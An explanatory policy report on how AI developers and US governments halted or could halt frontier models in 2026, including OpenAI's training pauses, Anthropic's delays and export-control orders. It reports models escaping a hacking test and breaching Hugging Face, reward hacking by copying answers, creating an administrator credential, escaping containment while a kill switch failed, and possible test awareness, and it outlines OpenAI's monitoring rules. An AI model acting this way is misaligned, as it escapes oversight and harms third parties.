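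Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company completed its goal of building a better internal team, after comparing an automated system with its bug bounties. The comparison covered only the filters against biological weapons.

The duties to delay in Appendix A, and the compulsory outside review, apply to models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. It is unclear whether any model now qualifies, because Anthropic based its decision on a trend and had just written that its newest released model had not crossed the threshold. One of the duties to delay could apply before a model exists, since it also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but it applies only while Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it was still "evaluating the implications". Version 3.4 was still the current policy on 2 December.

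### Who checks, and on what terms

Anthropic chooses its outside reviewers, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy requires them to understand how tests can mislead and to have no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. They receive the full Risk Report, except for anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may not reveal confidential information, but they can criticise the company freely and assess whether its redactions are justified.

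The terms of METR's reviews have varied. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other material, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but redacted nothing. In the November assessment, METR had much more access, but readers saw less of the evidence.

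METR is a nonprofit funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). AI companies do give it access to their models and don't charge it for using them. This is better than having companies pay for their own reviews, but METR still needs their cooperation. Anthropic invited METR back in August after its harsh review in May, which is some evidence that a reviewer can be frank without losing access.

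Anthropic's reason for the redactions could be sound, since publishing methods that speed up AI research might help its rivals move faster and make the problem worse. But this doesn't justify keeping the evidence from everyone outside Anthropic except METR, a small nonprofit. A government body or a second group of reviewers could see the full evidence in confidence and publish whether it agreed with METR.

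### Whether a trigger should leave room for judgement

Many companies' halt rules are vague about when they apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development. It acknowledged that such wording might be practical while the science is uncertain. But the wording makes a company's decisions hard to predict, and outsiders often can't tell whether the company has kept its commitments. A precise limit also lets people see when a company loosens it.

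The best argument for a vague threshold is that a fixed test can miss new dangers or stop a model that is far below the level that matters, which is partly why Anthropic replaced its fixed tests in 2024. Relying on judgement also let the company declare in November, on the basis of forecasts, that its research threshold had been met. If the rule had required an observed factor of 2, a reading of 1.97 would not have been enough. But relying on judgement had also allowed Anthropic to tell the public in August that the factor was below 2, when its private estimate was too close to 2 to tell.

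A rule can combine a fixed limit with judgement by allowing judgement only to add caution. For example, an observed factor of 1.5 could automatically require an outside review and stronger safeguards. Executives could act earlier if they saw other signs of danger, but they could not waive these requirements once the factor reached 1.5. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding requirements, but it has not yet set any for automated research.

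## Halts by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic met its automated-research threshold in November and announced within three weeks that it had delayed its next model, although meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige it to stop anything. By then OpenAI had halted some of its own training twice. Executives decided on most of these halts under pressure, but one followed from a threshold that OpenAI had written years earlier.

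### OpenAI's halt by date

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services. OpenAI brought in outside groups to investigate. One of them, Redwood Research, concluded that the models were trying to get a high score rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme (Fortune, 2026).

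| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach and pauses research runs that could execute code or reach the internet |
| July to August | OpenAI pauses RL training of its latest models for two weeks |
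| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and pauses Astra work that falls short of new security rules |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses the two-week pause and keeps its largest planned RL run on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large RL run |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is at the Critical level and that its safeguards are good enough for release |
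| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | An internal research model escapes from a restricted training environment |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its newest models again |

OpenAI's own technical report on the breach describes the May and June warnings, and Axios summarises the report in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". No rule required the on-call staff to stop the test in June, and they judged that they didn't need to.

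The technical report also helps explain why OpenAI paused RL training in particular. Agents whose tools were missing or broken learned to exploit flaws in their training environments instead. In one case, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward. Training was therefore teaching some models the behaviour that led to the breach, and more training in the same environments could have strengthened that behaviour.

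After the breach, OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. The two-week pause was narrower and covered only RL training on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended, and gave no start date. The announcement doesn't mention stopping any pretraining.

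On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and a few days of test results that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access, and let the rest continue. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

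OpenAI said that Astra played no part in the Hugging Face breach. But according to Axios' summary of the technical report, another internal model from the same family as Astra created an administrator credential for OpenAI's own systems during a separate test in July. The breach and the Astra finding would have been hard to treat as unrelated, and OpenAI cited both in August as reasons for slowing down.

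### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

The most precise rule to come out of the halt governs what staff do when a monitor flags a model's behaviour.

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word).
2. If something looks wrong, more powerful AI systems examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning they can read.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes.
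4. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. If those teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

When the monitors flag a model, people decide whether to pause it. The two 30-minute periods add up, so the model could keep running for an hour after the first flag.

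The new rule is still an improvement on June, when the staff on call could let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, and they couldn't have done so, because they had traced the activity to agents moving through the network. Like Tarn's, the rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and it works faster than any committee of outside scientists could.

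OpenAI requires this monitoring for RL training and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach. For Astra, the requirement covers all use with tools. Monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The amount varies widely between tasks, and the extra computing power is still needed after the halt ends.

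The monitors depend partly on the model's written reasoning. Forlini cites research by Anthropic and others that found this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

### How the halt ended, and began again

On 28 August OpenAI restarted "the large frontier RL run that was previously paused", after putting new safety and security requirements in place. This appears to be the run it had described ten days earlier as its largest planned run. The run was meant for future versions of Astra, so the version OpenAI was about to release did not depend on it. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

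On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as its framework requires.

Two results supported that judgement. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, targeted them in 56 percent of trials, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for Sol. About one in twelve of these requests still got past Astra, leaving filters and account checks to catch them.

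OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released Astra two days later and restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The release came 27 days after OpenAI had first raised the alarm. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The card advises reading those results alongside evidence of the model's awareness that it is being tested. This weakens the bait test, because the model might have left the bait alone after recognising it as a test.

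The new requirements soon failed in at least one place. On 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of a restricted training environment and escaped, and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Five days later OpenAI paused training of its newest models, hours after disclosing that it was investigating incidents from the summer in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites. The Norwegian news report *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* (Teknisk Ukeblad) adds that OpenAI would not resume until it was confident that further safeguards were in place, and that it expected to need more pauses.

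The September escape happened only 23 days after OpenAI restarted the large run, and the company had just spent weeks strengthening its containment. That doesn't prove OpenAI restarted too early, because the escape may have involved a different model and a different environment. The failed kill switch also raises a concern about the 30-minute rule, which helps only if staff who decide to pause a model can do so.

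### Anthropic's restrictions and its November delay

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find software flaws on its own. It chose a restricted rollout instead, according to Claw Times. In June it released a safer version, and its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". The restriction kept the model from most customers for about two months but did not stop its use altogether.

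After OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, *Fortune* reported that Anthropic had also paused some training after incidents with its own models. Anthropic's confidence in August is a reason to be careful with any developer's statement that it does not need to halt.

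On 30 November Dario Amodei announced several measures at once, and some news coverage ran them together. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), for example, described the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release. In Amodei's essay the six weeks apply to pretraining, and the other measures are separate:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.
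- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, which pushed back some launches.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

The pretraining delay will last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. Dozens of others had moved in earlier months.

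The 14-day wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called it a small first step and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks even a much larger slowdown would not be enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near a cliff, and the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

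### Why six weeks might delay danger by only two or three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6 percent of the six weeks.

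The forecasters simulated AI progress, with AI doing a growing share of the research, to estimate how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive if a developer delayed one pretraining run but continued research and development. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods and running experiments with help from existing models, so the delayed run can benefit from that work when it starts in January. The figure is the middle of a range of possible outcomes, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

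The 14-day wait does better in the same simulation, even though it is much shorter, because it applies to every new model.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | AI can fully automate AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
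| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The superintelligence figures come from a separate use of the project's model, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The paper attributes the waits' small effect to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. All the figures for the 14-day wait assume that the developer continues the practice for years if necessary, whereas Anthropic has adopted it as an experiment.

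These estimates could be far off, since nobody has seen AI automate its own development. But if the two-to-three-day figure is roughly right, Amodei's description of the delay as a large sacrifice is less convincing. Anthropic might lose six weeks of sales from the new model, but it would reach the most powerful ones only a few days later.

The estimate measures time rather than safety, so it leaves out most of what Anthropic said the delay was for. If the company spends the six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, dangerous capabilities could arrive almost as soon but pose less risk. Outsiders would need to know what Anthropic achieved by January to judge whether the delay was worthwhile.

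### The halts against the six parts of a rule

| Part | OpenAI's two-week RL pause | OpenAI's Astra halt | Anthropic's Mythos restriction | Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A breach; nothing written beforehand | Critical cyber capability, defined in OpenAI's framework | The model's hacking ability | A wish for a higher standard | Any new model that advances the frontier |
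| Standard of evidence | None stated | OpenAI "cannot rule out" the capability | Anthropic's judgement | Anthropic's judgement | Anthropic's judgement |
| Scope | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Astra's release, and work on it below the new security standard | General release | Pretraining of the next model | Use of the new model in capabilities research |
| Decider | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
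| Restart condition | Hardened training environments | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A version Anthropic considers safer | Six weeks pass and Anthropic is satisfied | Fourteen days pass |
| Sanction | None | None | None | None | None |

Only the Astra halt and the 14-day wait had triggers that the company wrote in advance. The duties to delay in Anthropic's policy could not have required the Mythos restriction, because they cover only models that can automate AI research.

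The 14-day wait is the only measure whose length a company set in advance, but its restart condition is weak. After that, Anthropic can use the new model for capabilities research even if testers have just found something alarming, unless this is prohibited under another rule. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and which work counts as capabilities research. For example, a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably could be classed as either safety or capabilities research.

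OpenAI chose the length of its own pauses and wrote some of the conditions for restarting during the pauses themselves. It told the public about the two-week pause only after it had ended. Anthropic announced its delay partway through and gave a minimum length, which at least lets people ask in January what has changed.

Hardly anyone outside could check whether the work had stopped. OpenAI said it would let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra, but testing a model's abilities wouldn't reveal which training runs were active. Liu's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026; the title begins "Slamming on the brakes"), published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reported that some internet users asked what evidence would let outsiders verify OpenAI's improvements. Others suspected that developers would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly.

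Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, so they may be better placed to notice a large training run. Employees would notice too. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that Amodei had made the delay so public that someone would probably blow the whistle if it were fake. That is plausible for a secret pretraining run, which would involve many people and chips. But a whistleblower would have nothing to report if Anthropic kept its word and moved the spare chips to later stages of training.

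### Did the voluntary halts work?

The Astra halt is the best evidence that developers can halt voluntarily. OpenAI had defined a dangerous level of ability in advance, and it acted when it could not rule out that a model had reached that level. It held back the release, strengthened its safeguards and published results that showed a better-behaved model. No regulator had ordered any of this. The halt also came at a commercially awkward time. Liu reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18 percent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion, and that some investors were disappointed because Anthropic was growing faster.

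By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both halted some training and had joined the other frontier companies in signing a letter calling for a slower pace. Amodei's theory is that a company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices because recruits and customers ask for them. There is little evidence of that here, since each company's first training pause followed an incident with its own models. Alarm over those incidents explains the pauses at least as well as imitation does.

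The first argument against relying on such halts is that little work stopped. Axios wrote in August that both companies were slowing some work, "but neither is stopping". Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, told *Time* that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. Ten days after that interview, the large RL run was under way again. Altman had said that he still expected to launch a new model soon and that the pause would affect only later releases.

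OpenAI also decided for itself whether Astra had reached the Critical level, which safeguards that level required and whether they were good enough. It may have been right on all three, but it had missed warnings in May and let a test continue in June, so it was not an obvious choice to be the only judge in August. TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* concluded that "the referee is absent" and that the norm was fragile.

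The motives for a halt are also hard to judge. By 11 September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had closed its $200-a-month subscription to new customers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman was discussing a joint pause with rivals in the same period. A pause in training can free chips for paying customers, so a company could have both safety and commercial reasons to pause but mention only safety. The safety reason may still be real, but a halt during a chip shortage is weaker evidence of what the company would do when stopping was expensive.

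Anthropic's delay didn't visibly cost its shareholders money either. Its shares, listed since 19 November, rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may have contributed, including rumours of a breakthrough in codebreaking. Investors may also have decided that six weeks mattered little, which is close to what the AI Futures Project concluded.

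The halts of 2026 suggest only that a developer will sometimes stop part of its work for a few weeks, especially after an embarrassing incident, and can use the time to make its models safer. None of them tested whether a developer would stay stopped for months while its safeguards remained inadequate and a rival overtook it.

Anthropic could face a small version of that test in January. When he announced the delay, Amodei said only that the standard for starting pretraining was higher than what the company had met at the time. If the run begins on schedule, outsiders will know that Anthropic believed it had met the standard, but they will need a more specific standard to judge whether that belief was justified.

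## What US law lets governments stop

No state regulator can stop Anthropic from starting a pretraining run before its safeguards are ready. California, New York and Illinois have laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, but these laws punish companies for misleading the public about safety or breaking their own published rules. The federal government did force two frontier models offline in June 2026, using export-control law that Congress had written for other purposes.

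### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties, but with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

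None of the three lets an official order a developer to stop training, using or releasing a model. At most, they make a company's own halt rule enforceable. Suppose Tarn promises in its framework to stop training any model that breaks into 75 of its 100 test networks, but then keeps training one that does. California's attorney general could sue, and a court could fine Tarn up to $1 million per violation. If halting would cost Tarn $50 million a week, that fine is less than it would lose in three and a half hours. Tarn could also delete the promise before breaking it, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

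These laws may even discourage companies from adopting halt rules, since a company can be held only to the promises it makes. OpenAI's instruction to halt at the Critical level, for example, appears only in its voluntary framework.

Two earlier bills went further. One, SB 1047, passed California's legislature in 2024. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, or using it for anything beyond training and testing. Before training began, the developer would have needed a way to shut everything down, including the training run. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it singled out models for their size and cost and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

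New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have prohibited deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and cut the fines.

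| Law or bill | Main duty | Could it stop a model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Don't release an unreasonably risky model; keep a working shutdown | Yes, if the attorney general won a court order |
| RAISE Act as first passed (2025) | Don't deploy an unreasonably risky model | Yes, if the attorney general won a court order |
| SB 53 (in force 2026) | Publish a framework and follow it | No |
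| RAISE Act as amended (from 2027) | Publish a framework and follow it | No |
| SB 315 (from 2027) | Publish a framework; annual audits from 2028 | No |

An FDA reviewer can judge whether a risk is "unreasonable" before a drug trial begins. Under the two state bills, the developer would have made that judgment first, and a court might have disagreed months later. That is a weak way to prevent a disaster, though a court order would still have forced the developer to stop.

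CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by a Washington research centre, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. The lead sponsors of the three state laws don't seem to think those laws are enough. In September, they asked the companies to negotiate a shared limit on how fast they develop AI, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but added that this would not replace legislation (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

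### The June export-control order

On 12 June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company. He required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model and threatened civil and criminal penalties for disobeying, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone that day.

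The order did not require Anthropic to stop development. Its American staff could go on using the models and training new ones.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers, but had never sent one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies two legal grounds:

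- a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
- a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Lutnick gave the second risk as his reason, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that gave access to the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It argued that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026).

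These two reasons call for different conditions for restarting. If the danger was foreign spies, Anthropic could have screened its customers. If it was the jailbreak, Anthropic had to repair the safeguards, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible.

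On 26 June the Commerce Department let roughly 100 vetted organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote that he had evaluated the "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, deal with them and cooperate with the government. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The department had demanded unbreakable guardrails but accepted a promise to cooperate, which suggests that the two sides negotiated the condition for restarting and had no fixed safety standard to apply.

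### Objections to the order

Lawyers doubted that giving someone access to a model counts as an export, because the user gets answers but never receives the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that under the department's rules, potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it.

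The department could reply that access to a model reveals some of its technology, because foreign developers can use the model's answers to train a rival, a process called distillation. But export rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that if this laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, distillation shouldn't make sharing a model's answers one.

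The order was also much broader than its stated purpose. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but under the order a Canadian nurse needed a licence just as a Russian officer did.

The process drew as much criticism as the law. The department gave no warning and published neither its reasons nor any test results. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" and reported that it apparently followed a jailbreak report from Amazon. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, so some people suspected the administration of punishing a company it disliked.

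The order is partly defensible. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gave the department a factual basis for fearing foreign military use, given the models' reported hacking abilities. And if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, attackers could have used it during a month of consultation. But an emergency would explain why the department acted before consulting, but not why it never published its evidence afterwards.

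Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later. Courts usually take far longer than that to settle such a question, so a company in Anthropic's position has a strong incentive to negotiate, even if it thinks the order is unlawful.

### A voluntary system or a licensing system?

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that it directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, then a framework under which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified. Developers that took part could give the government access to the model up to 30 days before release. Executive Order 14409 states that it does not authorise mandatory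 licensing of new models.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. Sam Altman called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the executive order had created an involuntary approval system for frontier models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion from the other side of American politics. They are formally wrong, because OpenAI would have broken no law by refusing, but they are probably right in practice. OpenAI made its decision while Anthropic's models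 were offline, and could see what might happen to a company that refused.

Under a normal licensing system, applicants at least know what they must show and how to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. The government can therefore delay a release without outsiders knowing what triggered the delay or what would end it.

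### Proposals for a legal power to halt

Anthropic had proposed that the government have a power of this kind two days before the government used one against it. Its June framework (Anthropic, 2026) called for mandatory testing by outside evaluators and accountability to the government. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026). The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and repeated violations, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* explains.

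In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed giving the government power over the release of AI models, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. A government agency or authorised private firms would test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government would decide based on the tests and could act only on those risks. Amodei asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but did not say who would hear appeals. Because the power would cover only release, a company could still use a dangerous model internally.

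In September Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown. His November essay set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Lotz reports that he still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable". He wants a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model can help build the next one. The wait would begin automatically, so officials would need to exercise little judgement, and the main dispute would be over which models count. The other principles are an outline, and Congress would have to specify who decides and how a company could appeal.

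The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does fill this in. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it posed an imminent risk of a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused over $1 billion in damage. If the secretary acted against Tarn's Heron model, the case would go like this:

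1. On day 0 Tarn receives a provisional order. The secretary must first give Tarn a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too close.
2. By day 10 Tarn can ask for a hearing, where the department must share the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. By day 40 the secretary rules on the hearing.
4. On day 45 the provisional order expires, unless the secretary has issued a final order with written reasons. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
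5. Tarn can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, but the halt continues unless the court suspends it.

Until the final order, a court could hear only constitutional objections. If the halt cost Tarn $50 million a week, it could lose about $320 million before a judge considered the evidence. Ignoring the order would cost more, since the fine is up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for ten years. Every order must state what would end it, and the secretary must lift it once those conditions are met, which is a firmer restart condition than any company's halt rule has.

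The bill's weakness is that, whereas the FDA can hold a trial because information is missing, the commerce secretary could act only after finding that a catastrophe was present or impending. A model that speeds up AI research might never meet that test, because the harm could come several models later. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a generally favourable commentary, notes that the bill provides no budget and no power to demand documents, and never obliges the secretary to act. The bill would also override the main parts of the three state laws, whereas Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

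The bill would make this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A future secretary might still repeat the events of June by using the same export rule and arguing that the ban didn't apply, since Lutnick's stated ground was foreign military intelligence.

On the same day, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a second bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large developers to maintain a working way to shut down their models. The homeland security secretary could order them to use it after certain incidents, including a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally killing at least ten people. The secretary would have to verify that the developer had obeyed, for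 example by inspecting its premises, and could fine it up to $20 million a day if it had not.

Rep. Lieu's office says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses both the Hugging Face breach and the problem that led the Commerce Department to use export law "awkwardly" against Anthropic. The bill's text fits neither case well. The secretary can act only after an incident, but in the Anthropic case in June, officials feared an incident that had not happened. The bill's definition of an incident also excludes those that occur during structured testing, which is how the Hugging Face breach began. A court might still count the breach because OpenAI's models left the test environment.

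| Power or proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June export order | Commerce secretary | None published | An ordinary lawsuit |
| Anthropic's June proposal | The government | Tests by outside evaluators | Protection against arbitrary decisions, with the form left open |
| Amodei's November principles | Left to Congress; the waiting period is automatic | Audits and evaluators inside the company | Left to Congress |
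| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A hearing within the department, then a federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | A finding that an incident has occurred | A petition within 48 hours, answered within five days; an appeals court within 60 days |

The FRONTIER Act went to committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as still pending there.

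### How good a decider is the government?

A government answers to the people who would suffer in a catastrophe and can enforce its decision, advantages that no company or outside panel can match. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but obeyed it within hours. A government can also stop several companies at once, which removes much of each company's reason to keep going.

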